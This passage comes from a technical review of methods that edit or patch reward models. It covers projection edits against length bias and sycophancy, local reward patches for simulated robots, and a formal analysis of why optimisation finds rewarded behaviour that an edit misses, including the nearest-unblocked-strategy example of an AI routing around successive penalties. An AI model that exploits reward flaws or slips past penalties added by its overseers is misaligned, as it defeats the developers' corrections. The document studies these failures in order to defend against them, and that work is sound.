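Projection did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. No projection reduced this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a direction for agreement overlaps with correctness, much as the length direction in the example overlapped with quality.

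The length probe also worked when Fein and colleagues used it to select responses. They fitted new probes on 293 open-ended prompts and tested them with best-of-64 selection on another 512. The average correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

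In the same open-ended test, Huang and colleagues' calibration did worse on both measures. Fein and colleagues point out that its curve pools responses to all prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to one prompt. Pooling is a weakness because training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high scores overall, the pooled curve includes that difference between prompts in its estimate of the effect of length. The probes also have a limitation, since Fein and colleagues fitted new ones for the open-ended prompts instead of reusing the direction from the maths problems.

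### HARVE

A developer may know that certain bad answers score well without knowing which feature is responsible. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) estimates directions from the failures. The team first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. Of these, 784 pairs concern law, policy or compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, and a language model rewrote each answer at almost the same length to add one fault, such as an invented court case or a reversed burden of proof. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

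Eight reward models scored the sound response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall, but there were severe failures on some kinds of flaw. When the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the sound response higher only 21% of the time.

HARVE edits the reward head in five steps:

1. Use the training pairs to find the three or four professional categories in which the reward model does worst.
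2. Within each of these categories, keep only the fooled pairs, in which the flawed response has the higher score.
3. Average the shift in internal state from the sound response to the flawed one over the fooled pairs, and scale it to length one. This gives a direction $v_k$ for category $k$.
4. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span all the $v_k$, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. The matrix $P = UU^{\top}$ then extracts the part of any vector that lies in this subspace.
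5. Replace the weights with $w' = w - \alpha P w$.

The fourth step matters because the directions overlap, and subtracting each one separately would remove the shared part more than once.

Liu and colleagues chose the edit strength for each model on a separate set of pairs, and every chosen value was above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50. HARVE therefore reversed the models' reward for these directions instead of just removing it. At 2.50, the component along the subspace becomes −1.5 times its original size, so the penalty is stronger than the reward it replaced. This may be useful when the direction is accurate, but it magnifies the effect of any impurity in the direction. In the example with three features, a strength of 1.25 would leave quality with a weight of only 0.07.

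Each direction was also estimated from few examples, about nine fooled pairs on average and sometimes only three, in spaces with 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions. A fooled pair is by definition one in which the shift raises the score, so a direction estimated from fooled pairs aligns positively with the reward head ($w \cdot v_k > 0$) whatever caused the failure. Liu and colleagues argue that fooled pairs isolate the right direction, because it aligns better with the reward head than a direction estimated from all the pairs (an average cosine of 0.24 against −0.05), but performance on new pairs is better evidence.

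Liu and colleagues report that, in the targeted categories, HARVE raised the share of pairs in which the sound response scored higher. They give the average gain across the eight reward models as 21.1 points, though their results for the individual models average 24.0. They also report that HARVE beat the better of two fine-tuned versions by 13.7 points. This comparison somewhat favours HARVE, because fine-tuning used only 157 pairs from the benchmark and kept the reward head frozen, which is the part HARVE edits.

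Outside the targeted categories, five models improved and three declined, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Results varied more on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark. The average rose for seven of the eight models, but for one of them accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat and fell from 36% to 29% on maths. RM-Bench is not a fully independent check, because Liu and colleagues consulted it when choosing the edit strength.

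The HARVE paper reports no tests under optimisation and lists this among the method's limitations. All the results are for fixed pairs of responses. Nobody used the edited models to select among new responses or to train a policy, so the 21-point gain does not show what an optimiser would find.

### BiasReducer

HARVE needs examples of each failure, and it applies the same edit everywhere. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with HARVE's, prepares edits for seven attributes in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

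The method first learns to detect the attributes. For each of 53,678 preference pairs, Liu and colleagues computed the difference between the reward model's internal states for the preferred and rejected responses. They trained an encoder to turn each difference into a set of coordinates, and a decoder to reconstruct the difference from the largest coordinates. Each attribute has its own coordinate. Training makes the length coordinate track the difference in word count, rise when a rewrite lengthens a response and fall when a rewrite shortens it. An extra coordinate captures changes that rewriting causes regardless of its purpose. On held-out data, the correlation between the coordinates and their attributes averaged 0.55, so the detectors are useful but quite imprecise.

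The next step is to find a direction for each edit. If $z_a$ is the coordinate for attribute $a$, the direction is its covariance with the internal state over ordinary responses:

$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a), \qquad w_a = w - \alpha\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

This is the same projection as before, written for a vector whose length is not one. At $\alpha = 1$, the edited score is uncorrelated with the coordinate on the training responses. Liu and colleagues also tried the decoder's direction for each attribute, but the average gains were at most 0.6 points on any benchmark.

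A covariance direction can include other features that correlate with the attribute. Suppose that quality and length have equal variance in the training responses and a correlation of 0.75, and that formatting is unrelated to either. The features' covariance with length is then proportional to $(0.75, 1, 0)$, the impure direction in the earlier example. The edit would change even a perfect reward model's weights from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(0.64, -0.48, 0)$. The perfect model's score correlates with length only because better answers are longer, but the edit removes that correlation as if it were bias. The assumption behind Huang and colleagues' calibration carries the same risk.

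BiasReducer limits the damage through its choice of edit strength. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues tried 12 strengths between 0.125 and 2 and discarded any that lowered accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than two points. They then chose the remaining strength that changed the scores most. This rule protects agreement with ordinary preferences, but it favours large edits without checking how much bias remains.

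For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes once by how strongly the original score varies with each one and once by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. The simpler version applies only the top edit. The fuller version combines up to four, weakening them if necessary to keep the total loss of accuracy within two points. The ranking uses the responses in the new dataset but not the labels showing which response people preferred.

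Across five reward models, the fuller version raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. A single edit raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, and the better of two fine-tuning methods raised it by 4 to 5 points on each benchmark.

The 18-point gain is the hardest to interpret. In each of Arena-StyleConflict's 1,000 pairs, people preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 30% longer with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured the shorter response would get every pair right, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a model with no length bias from one with the opposite bias. On this benchmark, BiasReducer gave one reward model a length edit of strength 1.5, which is past the point of zero correlation. The edits probably did not reverse the bias completely, though, because average accuracy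 rose from 33% to only 51%. RM-Bench-Hard is similarly one-sided, because the better response is always the plainer one.

### BiasReducer under optimisation

Liu and colleagues also optimised two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, against an edited reward from a single reward model built on Mistral 7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length and style. It separately judged whether each response was needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

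Liu and colleagues began with best-of-N, where the original and edited reward models chose from the same candidates. At N = 16, the fuller edit reduced the share of verbose selections from 65% to 55% for Qwen and from 70% to 57% for Llama. At N = 256, it reduced the share from 65% to 59% for Qwen and from 74% to 62% for Llama. Judged quality was equal or slightly higher with the edit at both settings. Under the edited reward, verbosity was four to five points higher at N = 256 than at N = 16. This small increase is consistent with stronger selection finding verbose responses that the edit misses. They state that sycophancy also fell, but give no figures for best-of-N.

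They then trained both policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each policy, the runs with the original and edited rewards used the same starting point, prompts, KL penalty and schedule. After 80 rounds, the judge assessed the policies on 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
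|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training policies against the reward model is a harder test than scoring fixed pairs, because each policy keeps producing new responses. Training on the original reward made both the Qwen and Llama policies more verbose and more sycophantic. Training on the edited reward avoided most or all of that increase, and the Llama policy ended up less verbose than it had started. Judged quality was higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama. An edit to the reward head can therefore keep working under at least moderate optimisation.

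Liu and colleagues report neither the KL coefficient nor how far the policies moved from their starting points, so it is hard to say how moderate the optimisation was. Eighty rounds may also be too few to expose a weakness, since over-optimisation barely showed early in training in the rent study by Wang, Du and colleagues. The samples are also small. If the prompts count as independent samples, the differences in verbosity between the two rewards are a little over two standard errors. The sycophancy rates rest on 3 to 11 responses in each group of 100, and each combination of policy and reward had only one training run.

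The larger gap is in the testing for side effects. BiasReducer can edit both verbosity and sycophancy, so the experiment mainly checked for faults that the method was built to reduce. The judge also looked for unsupported confidence, but the paper gives no results for it. Liu and colleagues did not measure formatting, invented facts or refusals to answer, where a substitute for the old bias might appear. The quality rating would catch some of these problems, but an average can hide a loss in one respect behind a gain in another. The Llama policy's unchanged rating is consistent with a clean correction, since the judge was told to ignore length, but also with a policy that became less verbose and developed a fault that the experiment did not measure.

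## Local patches that lower reward around known failures

A local patch lowers the reward only near behaviour that a checker has identified as bad, whereas an edit to the reward head affects the score of every response. Local patches suit faults that no single feature causes, such as a robot pose that happens to score highly. But someone has to find each fault, because the patch leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else.

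Malomgré and Simoens call their method flywheel patching, after *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), their wider proposal for maintaining AI systems. The proposal describes a repeating process in which separate people or programs search for failures, confirm them, sort them by priority and prepare corrections. Flywheel patching applies this process to a reward that a policy is training on.

### A precedent in model editing

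The closest precedent is GRACE, which corrects a language model one error at a time without changing its weights (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). It attaches a table of corrections to one layer of the network. Each entry has a key, a replacement output and a radius. The key is the layer's input for an example the model got wrong. If a new input to the layer falls within the radius of the nearest key, the layer outputs the replacement. Otherwise, the network runs as before.

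In one test, Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model and needed only 137 entries. The corrected model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. A larger initial radius carried corrections over to more rephrasings but interfered more with unrelated questions. The choice of layer also mattered, because a correction reaches a rephrasing only if the layer represents both questions similarly. Corrections don't extend to their implications. For example, if a developer updates the model's answer about the latest pandemic, its answer about the previous one stays the same.

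Flywheel patching also leaves the network's weights unchanged and stores corrections at points in its internal representation. Each correction subtracts reward instead of supplying a new answer, and its effect fades smoothly with distance from its point.

### The reward model underneath

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning rewards separately from policies, so that developers can inspect, edit and reuse the rewards. They patch MoE-GUIDE, a reward model from Malomgré and Simoens (2025), *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*. It consists of a few autoencoders, small networks that compress a state into a short list of numbers, called its latent vector, and then rebuild the state from it. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, each of three autoencoders compresses 111 measurements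 into 10 numbers. A gating network sets how much weight each autoencoder gets for a given state.

The autoencoders train only on states from expert recordings, so they usually rebuild similar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. A small reconstruction error gives a reward near 1, and a large error gives a reward near 0. But the autoencoders also rebuild some unfamiliar states well. In a three-dimensional grid world, models with 5 or 11 autoencoders gave high rewards to some regions far from the expert's path. In Ant, when the error threshold was too loose, policies collected almost the maximum learned reward while doing poorly at the task.

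The 2025 paper has a simple example of the danger. Six positions lie in a row, and the learned reward is 1 at the first three and at the last. Reaching the last position also earns 10 points from the task and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Malomgré and Simoens use in their experiments, moving back and forth among the first three positions forever is worth 100 points, while walking to the end is worth at most 14. The paper also includes a proof that a reward depending only on the state cannot change which policy is best, but this example contradicts it. The error matters here because patches also depend only on the state, so if the proof were right, no patch could change the best policy.

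### From a suspect state to a patch

The search program samples possible states, at first mostly around the recorded data. When it finds a flaw, it samples more states nearby, and gradually moves away from regions it has already explored. A state becomes a candidate if it breaks a rule and its reward is above a threshold, which ranges from 0.70 in the most lenient setting to 0.05 in the strictest.

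A verifier then confirms the violation. In the main experiments, it flags a state if any measurement falls outside that measurement's range in the demonstrations. Some versions widen the range by a margin. In other experiments, it applies rules written by an operator.

For each confirmed flaw, the program centres a new patch on the state's latent vector from the autoencoder with the highest gating weight. It then tests the patch on every demonstration state. In the standard procedure, none of these states may lose any reward. If one does, the program narrows the patch until it passes, or rejects it if it still fails at the minimum width.

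Malomgré and Simoens work through one such correction in a three-dimensional toy example. The search found a point with a reward of 0.68 that was 0.72 from the expert's path, beyond the limit of 0.34. The program gave the patch a width of 0.19, half the excess distance, and checked that it would hardly affect the accepted region. After the patch, the reward at that point was zero.

Over 12 rounds, patches like this removed all 4,927 flawed points on the grid and preserved all 783 accepted ones. Nobody trained a policy on the patched reward, and the check for remaining flaws used the same grid as the search. Neighbouring grid points were about 0.1 apart, while the minimum patch width was 0.03. A patch of that width has only about a quarter of its full effect halfway between two points, so flaws could remain between grid points.

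### How far one patch reaches

Each patch $j$ has a centre $c_j$, a width $\sigma_j$ and a strength $\eta_j$. For a state $s$, let $z_e(s)$ be its latent vector under autoencoder $e$, $q_e(s)$ the gating weight of that autoencoder, and $P_e$ the set of patches that belong to it. The total suppression is

$$S(s) = \min\Big(1,\; \sum_e q_e(s) \sum_{j \in P_e} \eta_j \, e^{-\|z_e(s)-c_j\|^2/(2\sigma_j^2)}\Big),$$

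and the patched reward is

$$r_P(s) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,r_{\max}]}\big(r_0(s) - \lambda\, S(s)\big).$$

Here $r_0$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ sets the scale of the suppression. The clip keeps the result between zero and the maximum reward.

Suppose there is one autoencoder and one patch, with full strength ($\eta = 1$), a width of 0.5 and a scale of 1. If the original reward is 0.9 throughout the area, the patched reward depends on distance as follows.

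| Distance from the centre | Suppression | Patched reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.765 |
| 1.5 | 0.011 | 0.889 |

The reward is zero only within about 0.23 of the patch's centre. A policy that moves a distance of 1 from the centre in latent space recovers 85% of the original reward, and one that moves 1.5 recovers 99%.

These are short distances in at least one of the environments. Malomgré and Simoens measured the distance from each of 2,000 Ant states outside the demonstrated range to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and the median was 1.22. At that distance, a patch of width 0.5 has about 5% of its full effect, so it would barely lower the reward for most of the bad states around the one it was made for. A patch of width 2.5 would keep 89% of its effect. The paper's settings allow widths from 0.15 to 4.

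### Where patches leave gaps

A flaw keeps its full reward if the search never samples it or the verifier fails to flag it. The range check tests each measurement separately, so it accepts any combination of values that are each within range. It could miss the paper's motivating example, the robot that holds an odd stationary pose instead of walking. If the demonstrations include a standing start, and each joint angle in the pose occurs somewhere in the walking cycle, every measurement is within range.

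Protecting the demonstrations can make patches too narrow. In the implementation, a patch has no effect beyond 3.72 widths from its centre, where the exponential term drops below 0.001. No demonstration state may lose reward, so they must all lie outside that radius. In the setting that Malomgré and Simoens call tight, the minimum width is 0.2, so a flaw within about 0.74 of a demonstration cannot be patched. These flaws are the most similar to good behaviour by the model's measure of similarity.

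Patches can also suppress too much reward and still pass the test, because the test covers only the demonstrations. A policy that is still learning visits many other states and needs some reward there to guide it. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, one set of patches cut the average return from 342 to 36, well below the 78 that policies reached with no learned reward. Relaxing the range check by one standard deviation raised the return only to 191. Malomgré and Simoens attribute the collapse to overly aggressive patching near the edge of the demonstrated range. This may only partly explain it, since this set was capped at 1,000 patches and an uncapped set scored 341.

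The latent space determines how many bad states one patch can cover. For the 2,000 Ant states, Malomgré and Simoens counted the patches of a fixed radius needed to cover a given share. Covering half of the states took 37 patches, three-quarters took 192, and 95% took 592. In the space of raw measurements, the counts were 26, 322 and 722. The latent space therefore reduced the number of patches needed at high coverage, but bad states outside the main clusters still required many more patches.

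Speeding up the calculation creates another possible gap. Comparing every state with every patch is slow when there are many patches, so Malomgré and Simoens use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each vector several short codes that nearby vectors often share. The program then considers only patches with a matching code. With 10,000 patches, hashing cut the time for 1,000 states from 175 milliseconds to 2.5. The paper does not report how often hashing misses a relevant patch, but when it does, the state regains some or all of its old reward. The default is four codes of at least 14 bits each. If each bit of a patch's code had a 90% chance of matching the state's, independently, and only exact matches counted, the program would find the patch about 65% of the time. Smaller systems can avoid this risk by checking every patch. With 800 patches, that took 0.36 milliseconds per state, slightly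 less than the 0.40 with hashing.

A patch that removes all of the learned reward may still leave behaviour unchanged, because the policy usually receives the task's own reward too. In the main Ant benchmark, a patch could remove at most one point per step, while the best patched policies earned nearly five points per step (a return of about 4,800 over episodes of at most 1,000 steps).

### Adding norms to a simulated quadruped

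To test whether patches can add norms that the demonstrations lack, Malomgré and Simoens simulated eight four-legged robots walking in both directions through narrow corridors. An operator wrote four norms: keep clear of walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep a distance from other robots. The demonstrations favoured neither side of the corridor, with 50.6% of corridor states on the right. Only two of the reward model's 23 inputs gave the robot's position, and most of the others described its joints, which made rules about position harder to express.

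The patches changed the reward as intended. Among states that still earned reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9% to 6.0%, and the reward in corridors was now 5.7 times as high on the right as on the left. The policies also changed, with right-lane occupancy rising from 50% to 98% and collisions falling from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. The control runs used identical patches with their effect switched off, so the difference came from enforcing the patches. This is the clearest evidence that local patches can instil a norm in a policy.

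The benefits varied by norm. Moderate enforcement of the distance norm raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, perhaps because robots that collide less often are easier to learn alongside. Keeping right slowed learning, and no run reached 50% success at one setting with 96% compliance. The wall norm had little effect under any method, in part because eight robots in a narrow corridor push one another against the walls.

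A patch has to lower the reward early enough for the policy to avoid the failure. Malomgré and Simoens's distance norm initially lowered it too late, so they also had to adjust the norm. With a required separation of 0.35, four robots collided 0.71 times each, compared with 0.72 without the norm. A robot covers about 0.35 in a single decision, so it could not turn away in time. Increasing the separation to 0.50 removed two-thirds of the collisions.

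### Patches or a check at every step

A developer who has a rule written as a program can run it throughout training and reduce the reward whenever the policy breaks the rule. In the quadruped experiment, Malomgré and Simoens compared patches with strict and graded versions of this runtime check. When they adjusted each method to allow 0.60 collisions per robot, task throughput was 3.62 with patches, 3.29 with the graded check and 2.87 with the strict one. The strict check could reduce collisions further than patches could, to 0.21 per robot compared with 0.27, but at lower throughput.

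A harder case used a version of Ant that pays 10 points for each checkpoint the robot passes. Three rules limited the robot's speed, tilt and hip movement. In about 78% of the training states, the robot already broke at least one rule, and it could earn rewards while breaking them.

| Learned reward | Return | Time spent breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patched for all three rules | 5.22 | 80.2% |
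| Strict runtime check | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Graded runtime check | 1.72 | 1.6% |

Patching raised the return but barely enforced the rules. The strict check had a low violation rate mainly because its policy hardly moved. Even the best return was poor, equivalent to about one checkpoint every two episodes. The runtime checks also penalised any state outside the demonstrated range, so they enforced more than the patches did, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. Most runs stopped at 480,000 to 490,000 of the planned million steps, and the paper gives averages over five seeds without error bars. Malomgré and Simoens describe the results as exploratory.

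A test on the demonstrations helps explain the weak enforcement. In a related Ant analysis with slightly different limits, a set of 1,063 patches lowered the reward by more than 0.1 on only 21.4% of the demonstration states that broke a rule. The average reward for rule-breaking states fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

When Malomgré and Simoens trained policies in Ant with its ordinary task reward, these patches did not help. Between 400,000 and 600,000 steps, policies broke a rule 82% of the time with the patches and 79% without them. The researchers attribute this failure to low coverage and the strength of the task reward. With the strict runtime check, violations fell to about 10% early in training but rose to 29% between 400,000 and 600,000 steps and 68% in the final 100,000 steps, by which time the policy was earning much higher returns. The check only lowers the learned reward and doesn't block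 any actions, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it too.

The main argument for patches is that they can store judgments that take too long to make at every step. A person may need minutes or hours to review a case, and Malomgré and Simoens measured almost six seconds per image for one combination of vision models. Applying stored patches takes less than half a millisecond. However, all their experiments used rules that a program can check quickly, so this advantage remains untested. For such rules, the results favour a runtime check if compliance matters most.

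### Returns on the main benchmark

The main benchmark consists of five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Policies received the task reward plus the learned reward, and the patches came from the range check. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Robot | Task reward only | Unpatched | Range check at every step | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 ± 15 | 342 ± 2 | 352 ± 2 | 341 ± 3 |
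| Hopper | 3,459 ± 127 | 3,540 ± 86 | 3,349 ± 109 | 3,544 ± 76 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 ± 916 | 4,146 ± 877 | 3,052 ± 1,085 | 4,535 ± 722 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 ± 657 | 10,646 ± 657 | 9,711 ± 626 | 11,091 ± 307 |
| Ant | 2,807 ± 1,149 | 3,974 ± 1,099 | 2,687 ± 1,241 | 4,816 ± 594 |

Patched policies had a higher average return than unpatched ones for four of the five robots. The largest gains, in Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, were only about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.8 standard errors with five seeds. Malomgré and Simoens also picked the best-performing type of patch for each robot. With the tight setting for every robot, patched policies averaged 10,097 in HalfCheetah and 3,827 in Ant, both lower than without patches. The benchmark therefore gives only weak evidence that patching improves returns.

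It is even weaker evidence of whether patches hold up under optimisation. A higher return does not show that the policy avoids the flagged states, and those states may not be bad. In HalfCheetah, the patched policies scored 11,091 while the expert scored 7,582, so some of the behaviour outside the demonstrated range may be an improvement. Training for HalfCheetah also shrinks the learned reward slightly at every update. With one update per step, less than 1% of it remains after a million steps, so the patches have almost nothing to act on.

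### Do policies gather beside the patches?

A policy could respond to a patch by moving just far enough away to regain the reward, as in the worked example. Malomgré and Simoens warn that policies can exploit errors in learned rewards in general, but their experiments don't show whether policies exploit the patches themselves. Neither their main results nor their appendices measure whether policies gather just outside the patched regions. *The Alignment Flywheel* leaves long-term adversarial adaptation to future work.

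Low coverage and a strong task reward could produce the high violation rates in Ant without any movement towards the edges of patches, so those rates don't show whether the policy exploits the patches. A direct test would record the distance from a policy's states to the nearest patch centre during training, and compare it with the distance for a policy trained with the same patches switched off. The quadruped experiment already has such a control. If only the policy with active patches came to concentrate at one or two widths from the centres, where most of the removed reward returns, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

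## Why optimisation reaches inputs an edit does not cover

Malomgré and Simoens did not measure whether policies gather beside patched regions, but there is a general reason to expect a policy to find whatever an edit has missed. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers fit an edit on a finite set of cases.
2. Some unwanted behaviour outside that set still scores highly.
3. The policy can produce that behaviour.
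4. Optimisation raises the probability of a behaviour exponentially in its reward divided by $\beta$.

If all four hold and the missed behaviour outscores everything else, it takes over once $\beta$ is small enough.

Finite tests miss rare faults more easily than one might expect. If a fault appears on average once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 will contain no example of it about 37% of the time. Developers would need to sample about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

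Responses with such faults can easily score well, because a reward model reduces everything about a response to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as a lossy compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. For instance, a flawed evaluator might score a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same. If one bad response scores highly, others probably do too.

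Most language models can produce almost any text with some small probability, so the third premise often holds in principle. The fourth follows from the formula for the optimal policy, in which a reward difference of $\Delta$ between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Optimisation can reach inputs the edit does not cover even if the policy has no intention of evading the edit. Ideal training from the same reference policy would produce the same policy if the developers had started with the edited reward and never seen the original.

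### Three behaviours

Suppose a policy can give three kinds of response to a prompt. Ordinary answers have a reference probability of 0.989 and a reward of 1. Exploit A, a type of bad answer that the reward model overrates, has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 3. Exploit B is a variant of A with a probability of 0.001 and the same reward. The developers notice A and set its reward to 0, but they miss B.

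Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling gives the optimised policy. At $\beta = 1$, before the edit, the exploits' combined share is

$$\frac{0.011\,e^{3}}{0.989\,e^{1} + 0.011\,e^{3}} \approx 7.6\%.$$

The table gives the same share for other values of $\beta$ and after the edit. The last column is for a different edit, which lowers the reward for both exploits from 3 to 1.2, leaving them with a tenth of their original lead over ordinary answers.

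| $\beta$ | No edit | A set to 0, B missed | A and B both lowered to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7.6% |

At $\beta = 1$, setting A to 0 removes 85% of the bad responses. At $\beta = 0.25$, however, three-quarters of the responses are still bad after the edit, and nearly all of them are B. Without the edit, B's share at that setting would have been only 9%. The edit didn't change B's score, but B's share rose because A no longer received most of the probability.

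B overtakes ordinary answers when their weights are equal:

$$0.001\,e^{3/\beta} = 0.989\,e^{1/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{2/\beta} = 989 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{2}{\ln 989} \approx 0.29.$$

More generally, if the exploits have a total reference probability $p$ and lead everything else by $\Delta$, they make up half of the responses at

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)}.$$

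With no edit, this happens at $\beta \approx 0.44$. The edit to A covers ten-elevenths of the bad responses the reference policy produces, but lowers the threshold only to 0.29. If a more thorough edit reduced B's probability to one in a million, the threshold would still be about 0.145. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the missed behaviour's probability, so making that behaviour a thousand times rarer only halves the threshold.

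The threshold, by contrast, is proportional to the lead. Cutting the lead to a tenth for both exploits lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.044. In this example, a partial correction that covers every variant withstands far stronger optimisation than a complete correction that misses a rare one. A test at $\beta = 1$ would have wrongly favoured the complete correction, by 1.1% to 1.3%.

Best-of-N behaves differently because it depends only on which response ranks highest. After the edit to A, it returns B whenever B is among the draws, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$. That is 1.6% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Lowering both exploits' scores to 1.2 still leaves them above ordinary answers, so best-of-N returns an exploit as often as it would with no edit, 16% of the time at N = 16 and 67% at N = 100. Whether a partial correction is worth making therefore depends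 on how developers will use the score.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a version of this problem long before anyone edited the reward models of chatbots. The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. When the AI becomes capable enough to plan on giving people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. The best remaining plan uses cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and the AI plans to research a new one. After further penalties, it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and later to run an advertising campaign for the drug. Each penalty excludes the plan that prompted it, but the next plan differs just enough to fall outside the penalty.

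The article gives three preconditions for this pattern. First, the system must be doing some kind of search, so that blocking one solution leads it to another that meets the same criterion. Second, the range of possible behaviour must be too rich to list all the relevant alternatives. Third, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second precondition, because a programmer who wants to forbid the centre square can check that no other square is a disguised version of it. Chess is too complicated to check in this way, but it fails the third, because its rules define winning exactly and a chess program doesn't need repeated patches to specify success.

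Reward models for language meet all three conditions. Policy optimisation is a search, the space of responses is enormous, and the reward model exists because nobody could write the goal down. The heroin story also relies on the AI becoming more intelligent, so that new plans keep becoming available. The three-behaviour example doesn't need this, because B was available from the start and optimisation only had to make it more common.

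The optimal policy depends on each response's score and reference probability, not on its similarity to the blocked behaviour, so the word "nearest" can mislead here. If B were a completely different kind of bad answer with the same score and reference probability, the table would be the same. Close variants are natural candidates because they often share whatever earned the reward. But a developer who searches only for variants may miss an unrelated behaviour that scores just as well, including one that happens to correlate with the feature the edit removed.

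Repeated patching has at least one real example, described in a comment under the forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led it to use warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones from the rear. The tournament directors found the tactic too powerful and, from 1982, made the exchange slower. In Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. This is an anecdote about game rules, but each change altered which designs won, and the search found them without any hidden aim.

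One commenter on the Arbital article objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise some quantity minus an improvised penalty, because such a design is plainly hopeless. The commenter saw the problem as a reason to avoid explicit maximisation, and expected that researchers would mostly avoid it anyway. Someone replied that the disagreement was about whether advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich space of options, whatever their designers call it.

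Later practice counts partly against the objection. Developers do use designs of this form when they subtract a length penalty from a learned reward and optimise the result. But they also limit how far the policy can move, and they start from a reward learned from many human judgments, so their design is more workable than the one in the story. The objection is more persuasive as a warning about what happens if those limits are loosened.

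### When a proxy cannot be hacked

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022 as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy lowers the expected true reward. A proxy would be immune if no change of policy could both raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

Even a proxy that ranks every response correctly can fail this test. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. One policy gives the best response 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time, so its average reward is 1.4 on both measures. A second policy always gives the middle response. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 1.4 to 1.5 but lowers the true reward from 1.4 to 1.

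The proxy fails because it exaggerates the gap between the worst response and the middle one. If a policy can mix responses in any proportions, average reward is a linear function of the proportions. Two linear functions never disagree about a change only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or if one of them is constant. So unless the proxy or the true reward is the same for every response, immunity requires

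$$r_{\text{proxy}} = c\, r_{\text{true}} + \text{constant}, \qquad c > 0.$$

For practical purposes, this is the true reward. No edit based on a finite number of cases could be expected to achieve it.

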